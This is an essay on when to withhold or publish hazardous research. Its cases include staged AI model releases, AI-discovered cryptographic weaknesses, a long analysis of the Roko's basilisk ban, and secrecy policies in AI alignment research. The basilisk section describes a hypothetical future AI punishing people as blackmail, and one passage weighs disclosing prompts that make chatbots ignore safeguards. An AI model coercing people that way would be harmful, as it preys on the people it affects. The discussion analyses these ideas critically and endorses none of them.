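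When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it had no similar case to learn from, and the delay lasted nine months. Its caution was more reasonable than it may look now, when GPT-2 is weak by the standards of later models. The staging gave other people time to study the smaller versions and build detectors. Nobody could tell from the outcome whether the delay had prevented any harm, because little misuse would be expected both if the delay worked and if there was never much to fear.

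Whittlestone and Ovadya add that people disagreed partly because they had different expectations of future models. Those who expected much more dangerous models soon thought it was worth practising restraint on a fairly safe one, while those who did not expect them saw only the loss of openness. Restricted release can also leave a few rich companies in control of a technology, which is a reason to let outsiders check a company's claims of danger.

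### Restricted access: the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither affected any system in use, so full publication was an easy choice.

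Other findings did affect such systems. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they want everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography. These newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses.

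The companies could hand out the remedy without revealing the flaw, an option virologists rarely have. Private warnings would not have been enough, since nearly every organisation with a computer network has to act. The warning also could not wait for a complete account. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the US National Security Agency's 2 December warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Anything they collect before the switch to post-quantum cryptography stays at risk afterwards.

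Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or explained whether the flaws weaken or break them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that this partial disclosure led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing but could not share the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common cryptographic methods. That advice may help an attacker decide where to look, although quantum computers already gave everyone a reason to replace both methods.

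The government may have wanted something stronger. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that at least three companies had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. It also reported that the administration asked them to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing accounts that it had asked for a pause.

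A pause, unlike secrecy, stops people from finding things out. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports the second point, since a third group could presumably do the same. This does not answer the officials' fear of theft, because a rival who could have made a discovery in three years is still better off stealing it today. The case for continuing the research therefore depends partly on how well the companies guard their work. Outsiders cannot judge that, and it is too early to know whether the warning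 gave defenders enough of a lead.

### Safeguards against a danger that nobody can rule out

AI companies have also had to act on dangers they could not measure in their own products. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which its policy reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. The safeguards included filters to block detailed help with such weapons and better protection against theft of the model. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause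 severe harm.

Both companies acted as if the danger were real, much as the worst-case rule recommends, but they didn't follow the rule to its conclusion. They chose a precaution that left the product available to nearly everyone. The filters blocked some biologists' legitimate questions, a far smaller loss than withholding the model would have been. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also tighten or relax the filters later, while an author has no such option after publishing a paper.

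A year later, the uncertainty remained. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but that passing these tests did not show the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials had not settled the matter, partly because stronger models appeared before the trials ended. The new policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI still ties its precautions to capability thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September the company placed its Astra model at the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and planned to release it broadly, but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

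If a company adopts safeguards because nobody can rule out a danger, they will remain until someone can. If no feasible test could rule it out, the safeguards are permanent in practice, and the company should justify them as permanent.

### Why past cases cannot show how often caution is right

Counting these cases would give a misleading picture of how often caution was worthwhile, because the cases that become public are not a fair sample. The botulinum sequence was released because the toxin proved treatable, and it might still be secret if no antitoxin had worked.

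Suppose that researchers withhold 100 ideas, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless. Three-quarters of the harmless ones later become public as people test them and stop worrying, but only a tenth of the dangerous ones leak. A historian looking at the public ideas would find 60 harmless ones and 2 dangerous ones, and might conclude that withholding was a mistake 97 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 80 per cent.

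Outsiders cannot correct for this by guessing what is hidden. On 28 November 2026, Cook (2026) discussed a rumour that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to suspect that they had no such breakthroughs in encryption, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*. A week later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed such breakthroughs, which VandeHei reports had stayed secret for months.

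The harm that publication does is just as hard to count. Al-Zawahiri's note about the enemy's warnings is known only because a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it. Nobody can check whether people who stayed silent prevented a disaster, so they can also take credit for preventing ones that would never have happened.

A harmless outcome does not prove that the caution was a mistake. In the running example, a person facing a 1 in 1,000 risk is right to withhold the idea, even though publishing it would do no harm in 999 cases out of 1,000. It is fairer to judge the decision by whether the estimate was reasonable on the evidence available, and whether a less restrictive precaution would have worked as well. The botulinum team's estimate was reasonable, but a less restrictive precaution may have worked as well. A confidential register of withheld ideas, with the estimated risks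 and the reasons, would allow a better count of how many turned out to be harmless, if someone reviewed it after a few decades.

### Setting a review date

In his cable, Weisskopf proposed delaying the fission papers "until it is certain" that nobody need fear harm from them. No evidence could meet that condition, so a delay on those terms would be permanent. A useful review needs a date and a list of findings that would change the decision.

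The review date depends on how fast evidence arrives and how much harm a needless delay does. Suppose evidence clearing the idea takes ten months to appear on average, and nobody notices it until the next review. If each month of silence after the evidence appears is a loss of 5 units, and each review a loss of 10, the total loss would be about 108 units with monthly reviews, mostly in reviewers' time. It would be about 93 with reviews every two years, mostly from delay, and about 39 with reviews every six months, which is close to the minimum. If a fix has a known completion date, the review should fall just after it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, but other organisations will probably take longer, and their progress determines when publishing the methods would be safe.

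Some events should prompt a review before the date. For something like the botulinum sequence, a team could write down at the start:

| What the team learns | What it will do |
|---|---|
| An independent laboratory neutralises the toxin with an antitoxin already in stock | Publish the sequence |
| Two independent laboratories find that no antitoxin works | Give the sequence to antitoxin makers only, and set a new date |
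| Somebody else publishes the sequence | Stop guarding it and put the effort into treatment |
| A new technique makes the toxin much easier to produce from a sequence | Review at once, and consider tighter limits |
| Nothing new by the review date | Ask somebody who took no part in the first decision to look again |

Writing the list early matters because people who have defended a secret for a year tend to find reasons to keep it. The team can also see from the list whether anyone is going to look for the evidence. If the first row requires a laboratory to test the toxin, the team has to send a sample to a laboratory.

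The fourth row covers a danger that grows. The 1940 *Scientific American* article reassured its readers with a French experiment in which the chain reaction in a mass of uranium under water died out. The French team had cautioned that this might hold only under the conditions of its experiment, but most scientists thought it very likely true in general. *Don’t Worry* points out that engineers then changed the conditions by using a better moderator to slow the neutrons or a different form of uranium. A record of why an idea seems safe should therefore name the conditions the judgement depends on, so that a later reader can tell when one has changed.

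The team also has to decide what happens if the date passes and nobody acts. In computer security, the default is often to publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, because vendors tend to put off repairs without a deadline. Publishing by default suits a flaw that a patch can fix, but it would be reckless for a way to make a virus more contagious, which should stay secret until somebody decides to release it. The team should record who is responsible for that decision, who would take over from them, and where the only copy is, since the author may have changed jobs before the date arrives.

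## A case worked through: the ban on discussing Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He suggested that a powerful and otherwise benevolent AI might one day punish people who had known about threats to human survival but had not given all their spare money to reducing them, because the prospect of punishment would have made them give more. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, so reading the post might be dangerous. Most readers rejected the argument because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past, and because the unusual decision theories under which the threat might still work require people to know far more about the AI than anyone does.

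Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and had described Pascal's mugging three years earlier, deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject. He and many of the forum's users wrote down their reasons, so an outsider can check the decision step by step.

### Yudkowsky's two accounts

Yudkowsky explained the ban at the time in an angry comment, partly in capital letters, in which he called Roko an idiot. He gave two reasons. The first was that the post might give people "horrible nightmares". There was some evidence for this, since Roko had mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute, was already having nightmares about the idea. The second was that thinking about a blackmailing AI in enough detail might give it a motive to carry out its threat. Even Yudkowsky considered this speculative. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try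 knew the necessary detail, and was not sure that he knew it himself, but he wanted people to be extremely conservative about the risk. In the same comment he also suggested a defence, which was to ignore all such blackmail and so remove the motive for it.

He gave a fuller account on Reddit in 2014, writing that he had always thought Roko's version was wrong and had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko without making this clear. He had deleted the post because he feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work. He saw no benefit to anyone in reading about such ideas, so their probability did not matter to him. He was also outraged that Roko had published something Roko believed might get its readers tortured.

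In the same account, Yudkowsky said the obvious procedure for potential infohazards was not to post them on the internet. He thought people with expert knowledge should not discuss them at all, even to explain why a particular one fails, in case somebody finds a way to repair it. He admitted that he was writing his own explanation with some reluctance for this reason.

He wrote the second account after four years of ridicule, so it may make his thinking in 2010 look tidier than it was. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) prompted a debate about this, in which one commenter argued from the 2010 comment that he had been genuinely scared. That may be true, but it is consistent with the later account, in which he admitted fearing a variant of the idea. A clearer difference is that he did not give the lack of any benefit as a reason for the ban in the 2010 comment,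 so he may have added that premise later.

### A premise of zero benefit

The reasoning in the 2014 account is the worst-case rule with a stronger fifth premise. Yudkowsky assumed that nothing is lost by withholding an idea, whereas the rule assumes only that little is lost. This closes the gap in the original argument. If publishing has no benefit, the break-even probability is zero, so any chance of harm justifies silence. On that assumption, Yudkowsky was right that he did not need to know how big the chance was.

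It also explains how Yudkowsky could reason this way after refusing to pay Pascal's mugger five dollars. He thought people would lose nothing by staying silent about the basilisk.

The conclusion depends on the benefit being exactly zero. If reading the post has even a slight benefit, somebody has to estimate the chance that an unknown variant of a failed argument would work. Yudkowsky's premise also covered only what a reader would gain from the post, but he was deciding whether to impose a ban, which can do harm even if the banned text is worthless.

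### The argument among users

One user who supported the ban set out a better calculation. It needed four quantities: the probability *p* that the idea was dangerous, the size *M* of the harm if it was, the cost *C* of suppressing it, including lost goodwill and credibility, and the cost *D* of not suppressing it, including distress to readers even if the danger was imaginary. Suppression is right if

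*pM* + *D* > *C*.

The user complained that other people rounded a small *p* down to zero, saw that *D* was not huge, and stopped there. He said his own calculation favoured suppression by so many orders of magnitude that anyone who disagreed was missing information or had made a mistake. He added that this would hold even if either *p* or *D* were zero. If *p* is zero, the calculation includes no danger from an AI, so he was claiming that the distress alone outweighed all the ban's possible downsides.

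Another user replied that the sum left out whether suppression would work. If it prevents a share *e* of the harm, its value is

*e*(*pM* + *D*) − *C*,

and clumsy suppression could make *e* negative. Suppose that 1,000 people would have read the post if Yudkowsky had left it alone, that 200 had read it before he deleted it, and that the ban made another 5,000 curious enough to look for a copy. The number of readers rises from 1,000 to 5,200, and *e* is −4.2. The ban then does more harm the more dangerous the idea is. The first user had argued that a large enough *M* can outweigh both a small probability and a large cost, but if *e* is negative, a large *M* is a reason against the ban.

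The same critic thought distress to readers was a good argument for the ban and should have been the main one. Moderators could have explained this argument without describing the dangerous part of the idea, so the rule could have been open instead of secret.

Someone else defended the deletion by saying that no post is worth keeping if it raises the chance of an AI going wrong by a trillionth of one per cent. Applied to the roughly seven billion people then alive, that is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives, so the defence works only if it also counts a vast number of future people. A critic answered that nobody could estimate such an effect with any confidence, or even tell whether the post raised or lowered the risk. The critic added that deleting posts made the community look paranoid, which would hinder its work on AI safety and might raise the risk, and that without nearly bulletproof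 reasoning, the excuse "can be used to justify almost anything". Others gave examples of what it could justify, from punching a man before he could say something stupid to killing people.

Someone replied to the four-quantities comment by comparing its argument to Pascal's mugging and asking why people who refuse to pay the mugger should not also dismiss the basilisk. The comparison is a fair objection to the defence that relied on a probability of a trillionth of one per cent, but not to the argument from distress, which involved neither a tiny probability nor a vast loss.

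The secrecy of the calculation annoyed people as much as its contents. "Support your assertions, or drop them," another user wrote. Supporters of the ban answered that they could not give their reasons without spreading the idea, and one suggested trusting Yudkowsky because he had been right about many other things. Critics pointed out that experts tend to be overconfident just outside their own field. Yudkowsky had thought hard about decision theory, but whether a ban would work depended on how people react to bans. The critics were right about this, and people could see that without knowing the secret reasoning.

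Another supporter of the ban argued that if the post was false, it did not deserve protection, and if it was true, no informed person would want to read it. But the ban also covered discussion of why the post was false, which is what a frightened reader needs. Understanding a mistake can also be worthwhile, which is why people teach Pascal's wager.

### What the ban led to

The ban lasted about five years. Moderators kept deleting comments, and some users discovered only by chance that theirs were gone. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user waitingforgodel described a protest in which he would respond to each deletion with an email or phone call that he believed would slightly raise the risk to humanity. Another user doubted that an email could have that effect. Waitingforgodel was also building a website to republish whatever the moderators removed. The ban had created an opponent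 with a reason to spread the forbidden material.

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki, a sceptics' website, and wrote that LessWrong's users believed in the idea. This grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the subject for years because LessWrong had none. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and the webcomic xkcd mentioned it. A music video and a play followed. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018), an academic article, treats the idea as a form of implicit religion. The popular-science site IFLScience advertises it as "the banned thought experiment you might regret reading about".

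Much of this coverage got the story wrong. Bensinger points out that Roko was arguing *against* building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, since it might resort to torture. When somebody objected that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates, Roko said he was on the mob's side. Other websites described the basilisk as an argument for giving money to AI research, but gave no example of anyone using it that way. They also took the ban as evidence that the forum's users accepted the argument, and the users could not correct this on their own site. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), by a blogger outside the community, calls it basically a meme for mocking LessWrong and says it is unclear how seriously anyone took it.

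When the community surveyed its current and former members in 2016, 5 per cent of those who answered the question thought Roko's argument was correct. Another 23 per cent thought it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 72 per cent thought it was wrong. Only a fifth had read it in Roko's post, about as many as had read it on RationalWiki. Of the roughly 1,500 people who answered a question about how long they had worried about it, 93 had worried for a day or more and 13 for a month or more. The answers were anonymous and some may have been jokes, but they suggest that a few people were seriously distressed. Yudkowsky was therefore reasonable to worry about nightmares, which makes it worse that the ban brought the idea to more people.

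A researcher whose work Roko had drawn on reached much the same view within months. He thought the information probably did most readers more harm than good, though he considered this estimate unstable. He still called the deletion a clear mistake because it had led more people to read and think about the idea.

This one unusual incident doesn't show that suppression usually fails. Even without a ban, people might have spread a story about a thought that harms whoever thinks it. A commenter under Bensinger's post observed that nobody hears about censorship that works, and mentioned a Reddit technology forum where a program had removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed.

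### Where the decision went wrong

A proper assessment would have started by separating two hazards: the distress the idea caused and the danger from a future AI. The distress was easy to describe, and one person was already suffering from it. The danger from a future AI had a mechanism only in Roko's version, which readers had examined and found faulty. Nobody had described the unknown variant, so nobody could check it for faults. One could as easily imagine a variant in which the AI punishes people who hide the idea, so the two cancel out, as with the dropped pencil.

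The two hazards also called for different precautions. A warning label can protect readers from distress, but only if it is too dull to make them curious. One user's warning was likely to attract readers, because it told them that their curiosity about the thread was affecting their judgement and that they should stop reading and trust him.

Yudkowsky was also deciding about an idea that was already public, and at least one user said he had a copy of every deleted post. The number of future readers a ban would keep from seeing the idea depended mainly on how quietly Yudkowsky could impose it.

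He skipped the calculation because he thought zero benefit made it unnecessary. The user who attempted one included the loss of goodwill but kept his numbers private, so nobody could check whether he had allowed for the curiosity a ban would cause.

The largest omission was the harm done by silence. The deletion removed the rebuttals along with the post, so anxious people who met the argument elsewhere could not find them on the forum where it began. Silence may also have done more serious harm. If some AI design really did lead to blackmail, its designers needed to know, and LessWrong was then one of the main places where people discussed such flaws. Bensinger answered that anyone who took the danger seriously should have raised it privately first. He also noted that Roko could have made his moral point in one sentence without mentioning blackmail, by saying that an AI that cares only about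 the total good might commit atrocities to achieve it. Roko could have published that and left out the part he thought dangerous. This is a good criticism of Roko, but it also shows that a ban on the whole subject was broader than it needed to be.

The decision rule was defensible only if discussing the idea had no benefit. The first condition for letting the worst case decide is that someone can describe how the harm would happen, so that another person can find fault with the explanation. A feared variant that nobody can describe fails this condition. It probably also fails the last condition, that little is lost by staying silent, because the ban's drawbacks were not small.

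Both men seem to have acted without advice. Roko believed that his post might endanger its readers and published it anyway, although he had shared a home in Oxford with the researcher whose work he was using. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that the post had surprised him and that he had felt "genuine emotional shock". Neither of his accounts mentions asking anyone before he replied. A colleague who knew no decision theory could have told him that shouting about a dangerous secret on a public forum would make people want to know it.

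The response combined the disadvantages of publicity and secrecy. Yudkowsky told everyone in his comment that the idea might be dangerous, and the ban then stopped him from explaining that he thought Roko was wrong. Bensinger argues that if Roko's argument seemed repairable, Yudkowsky should not have scolded him in public, and that if it did not, a continuing ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

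### What a quieter response might have done

Yudkowsky could have privately asked Roko to take the post down. This might well have worked, since one reader recalled that Roko came to agree, after some discussion, that spreading the idea was risky. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. If he had removed the post himself, there would have been no censorship to protest.

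People who had already read the post would have noticed a silent removal, and users who later found their own comments missing were angry that nobody had told them. A short public note would have been better. It could have said that the author had withdrawn a post that upset some readers, that most people thought its argument failed, and that anyone worried about it could write to a moderator. The note would have broken Yudkowsky's rule against explaining why a hazard fails, but only slightly, because most people who hear the argument easily see the main objection, that punishing people cannot change the past.

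Another option was to do nothing, which Bostrom thinks is often best. The rebuttals would have stayed next to the post, and the post might have been forgotten, like most failed arguments on a forum. Some readers would have had nightmares, so the private request still seems slightly better, but either option would probably have exposed fewer people than the ban did.

In *Todays xkcd* (2014), users discussed how to limit the damage. They suggested a calm page in plain language, an amused apology, and even selling toy basilisks to raise money. One complained that Yudkowsky's explanation was hard to find in comments while RationalWiki had a well-organised article. Several people reported that Yudkowsky had removed them without warning from the LessWrong group on Facebook after they discussed the *Slate* article. He replied that he had been removing people who made stupid comments of all kinds,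 but some members saw it as a return of the old ban.

The ban had ended by the time LessWrong published its own page on the basilisk in October 2015. It had never had a published review date or a list of findings that would end it. If the worry was that some unknown variant might work, only a proof that no variant could work would have settled it, and nobody had a decision theory complete enough to provide one. A review after a month could have addressed the easier question of whether the ban was reducing the number of people who read about the idea.

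## Deciding whether to publish AI safety research

Researchers who try to make AI safer face this decision more often than most scientists, because understanding how an AI system works helps people both to control it and to build a stronger one. They call work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend "alignment", and work on making them more powerful "capabilities". Many fear that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, before anyone knows how to align it. A single result may bring both AGI and a way to align it closer.

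Researchers can seldom tell at the time how much a result will help safety and how much it will help people build more powerful AI. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, illustrates this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number, so the user knows how large the error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety idea like this would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A safety idea like that might open a new route to powerful AI years later, and Soares thinks it is very hard to tell beforehand which type one has.

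### Keeping research private by default

Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In the same post he announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. He wanted to delay releases, possibly for a very long time, because it was so hard to foresee where an insight might lead. Researchers had also noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose implications they had not had time to check, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Outsiders made little use of MIRI's half-finished ideas anyway, and explaining them took time.

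He expected substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money, get outside criticism and work with others on the same problems. He still thought the policy would speed up the research overall. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction to potentially dangerous research that its reporters had seen. But much of the case for it was about the researchers' productivity and would have applied even if their results were harmless. The evidence on productivity was mainly the researchers' own impression of how well they worked in private.

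One institute's silence achieves little if others publish the same ideas. In 2020 an alignment researcher called for a policy that the whole community could share, since organisations that had rules did not discuss them and individuals could hardly be expected to work out their own. The researcher argued that most results should be public as long as no single group could build safe AGI alone, and that the reasons for secrecy would grow stronger only as one group came close. The researcher wanted to withhold dangerous results mainly from other AI researchers, rather than from the public. A critic replied that AI researchers should help draw up any rules that affect their field.

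Another participant suggested that a researcher could publish a slightly worrying result without publicity, perhaps under a pseudonym, because so many AI papers appear that hardly anyone notices one with five citations. Somebody else replied that software for comparing writing styles might one day identify the researcher and draw attention to the very papers they had wanted to keep quiet.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets such rules for a company that does alignment research. Conjecture labelled each project secret, private or public. Only people named on a list could know about a secret project, and only certain groups could know about a private one. A coordinator, at first the head of the company, knew about every project. The company kept the lists short because large groups are more likely to leak secrets. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every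 secret, the chance that all of them do is 21 per cent.

Conjecture's policy covered information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as code or theory for training AI systems faster. It also covered the company's use of, or even interest in, a published technique for faster training, because revealing this might draw attention to the technique, a risk called an attention hazard.

Making a project secret was much easier than releasing it. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal. To move a project from secret to private, every member and the coordinator had to agree. To make it public, every member and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company had to agree. If a harmless project had six members, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, all six would agree only 53 per cent of the time, so the members alone would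 keep nearly half of such projects private.

For doubtful cases, Conjecture advised its staff that "it is safer to assume risk". This is close to the worst-case rule, except that the assumption was meant to be temporary. A small secret project could investigate the idea and make it public if it turned out to be safe. Readers objected that the policy specified who decides but, apart from its list of examples, gave little guidance on how to recognise a hazard. They also objected that waiting for a busy coordinator's permission to consult a colleague could delay a project by months.

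By 2024 one writer wanted alignment researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI. The writer argued that the people trying to build powerful AI are more numerous and better funded than those trying to align it, so they will make more use of almost anything published. Even insights into how AI systems work internally would mostly help companies go faster. The writer also objected to repeating ideas that are already public, because few people give an idea exactly the attention it deserves and every mention adds some. The writer admitted that there was no good system for sharing such work privately, and advised people who could not keep their ideas to themselves to think about something other than AI. This would make alignment harder to solve, but the writer thought publishing as usual was worse.

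### Comparing two kinds of progress

The plea told researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities. A participant in the 2020 discussion had proposed a way to compare the two. In this model, research increases both safety and capability, and the outcome is good if safety reaches its threshold before capability reaches its own. Because nobody knows where the thresholds are and any one result adds little, a researcher using the model should publish a result if its ratio of safety to capability is higher than the ratio for the rest of the field's future work.

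To see why, suppose that the field adds *a* units of safety and *c* units of capability each year, and that a new result would add *s* and *k*. Publishing it brings the day when capability reaches its threshold forward by *k*/*c* years. In that time the field would have made *ak*/*c* units of progress on safety, which the world now loses. Publishing leaves more safety in place on the critical day if

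*s* > *ak*/*c*, which is the same as *s*/*k* > *a*/*c*.

The result doesn't depend on the thresholds, so nobody needs to know them. Suppose the field adds 10 units of safety and 100 of capability a year, and a new test for deceptive AI would add 1 unit of safety and 4 of capability. Publishing the test brings the critical day forward by about two weeks, in which the field would have added 0.4 units of safety, so the net gain is 0.6. If the test added only 0.3 units of safety, publishing it would do slight harm. The first version is worth publishing even though it adds four times as much capability as safety, because the field as a whole adds ten times as much.

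The researcher who had called for a shared policy agreed that this reasoning holds under its own assumptions, but offered two corrections. The first applies to people who expect to produce more results. An institute might add 5 units of safety and 1 of capability every year, on top of the field's 10 and 100, and then get an untypical result that would add 0.5 and 4. The result's ratio of safety to capability, 0.125, is better than the field's 0.1, but publishing it would also leave less time for the institute's better work. The world would gain 0.5 units of safety and lose 15 × 4/101, or about 0.59, so the institute should withhold the result. The correction hardly matters to a lone researcher whose output is a tiny part of the total.

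The other correction accounts for luck. Suppose that capability will reach its threshold in ten years, and that the world needs 120 units of safety by then but is on course for 100. If each year's progress on safety varies randomly around 10 units with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of reaching 120 in time is about 10.3 per cent. Publishing a result worth one average year of research adds 10 units of safety and 100 of capability, which brings the threshold a year closer. The expected total is still 100, but with only nine years of random variation left, the chance of reaching 120 falls to 9.1 per cent. Someone who thinks the field is heading for failure should therefore publish only results that are clearly better than average. For an optimist the effect is reversed, because fewer years leave less room for bad luck.

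The hard part is estimating *k*. Suppose a result adds 1 unit of safety and probably nothing to capability, but might turn out like probability theory and add 500 units of capability, or five years' worth. The world would then lose 50 units of safety. The break-even probability is 1 in 50, so the researcher should publish if the chance is 1 in 100 and withhold if it is 1 in 20. Few people could tell those two chances apart for a new idea. Still, under this model, "it might speed up AI" is not a sufficient reason to withhold a result, even for someone who thinks faster progress is dangerous.

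### Whether the secrets are worth keeping

Perhaps the chance is usually far below 1 in 50. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, argues that most ideas that alignment researchers keep secret are neither new nor effective. Beren, who had worked at Conjecture, often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous and later learned that it had been in print for years, with mixed results. Someone who thinks an idea is dangerous has little reason to search the literature thoroughly, since they don't intend to pursue it. An obvious idea may also be missing from the literature because several doctoral students tried it and failed, and journals seldom publish failures.

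Secrecy makes it hard to correct a mistaken claim that an idea is dangerous, because nobody can point out that the idea is old or doesn't work. The person who made the claim still gets credit for being both brilliant and responsible. Managers can also use supposed hazards to avoid explaining their decisions or to isolate staff who might compare notes. Beren thinks sharing secrets within a trusted circle is a poor remedy, because most of the insights a young field needs will come from people outside that circle. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and he could not have done it if a few professors had kept physics to themselves.

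Beren would accept a claim that an idea is hazardous only with strong evidence from experiments that:

1. it advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference;
2. it works on real systems at scale;
3. people in machine learning do not already know it;
4. it has no implications for safety.

Beren presents this as a remedy for overuse, not an absolute rule, and would still keep quiet about a technique that made training a hundred times faster.

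One alignment researcher, whose own work was further from the mainstream, objected to several of the criteria. Whether an idea is hazardous depends on who says it and to whom. An unknown person who correctly predicts the next great change in AI will be ignored, but a famous speaker at a big conference could redirect the field. The test at scale would also miss the most important ideas. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, the first rocket parts would not improve an aeroplane, and a theory that explains one part of how the brain works might likewise achieve nothing until somebody supplies the rest. The researcher would also ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to publish the same idea before AGI arrives. If so, an alignment researcher can often hold it back and work on something else in the meantime. Waiting loses little, and does no harm if the idea is wrong.

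The fourth criterion also conflicts with the ratio model, because under it researchers would release any result with some use for safety, no matter how small that use was compared with the result's effect on capabilities.

Readers of *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a discussion of Beren's essay, disagreed about how often one idea changes a field. Some cited Claude Shannon's theory of information from the 1940s as an example. Before Shannon, engineers assumed that telephone calls and telegrams needed different equipment. He showed that every channel has a single capacity, measured in bits, and can reliably carry any message that contains less information than that. His office mate Richard Hamming published the first efficient error-correcting code in 1950. A sceptic replied that such codes are useful only with digital computers, which had just appeared, so other engineers would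 soon have found them. Another participant noted that AI's recent successes came largely from more computing power and data, while theory lagged behind.

Beren and the critics partly have different ideas in mind. Beren is probably right about the typical secret, and the critics themselves say the examples that impressed them are rare. But the criteria work worst in those rare cases, where a mistake matters most. A researcher can reduce both problems by searching the literature thoroughly and then showing the idea to one trusted person who builds AI systems for a living. An engineer who tried the technique in 2019 can quickly say that it failed, which an alignment researcher may not know.

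### Who can use a published result

When results could help criminals or hostile states, the question is instead whether publishing them would help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that AI researchers who defended openness had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and an automatic update can deliver the patch to everyone.

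AI misuse often lacks such a remedy. Thieves have obtained money by using an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no update can change. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls, and false alarms would be a nuisance. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the makers of Grover, a system that writes fake news, filtered its articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of openness, which might still outweigh the harm.

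They find that publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Different parts of a release therefore help different attackers. A capable group can rebuild a program from a paper's description, so withholding the code mainly stops less capable groups. A finished model is most useful to people who cannot afford to train one.

Whether to publish a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards depends partly on whether the flaw can be repaired. If the model runs only on its maker's computers, the company can repair it for all users, so it makes sense to warn the company privately and then publish. If thousands of people have downloaded the model, nobody can repair every copy, and publication helps attackers for as long as the copies are in use.

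Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This test agrees with the earlier calculation about ideas that others may publish. But it is hard to get a whole field to follow one rule, and a researcher who holds back alone bears the loss while others carry on.

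### What secrecy cost

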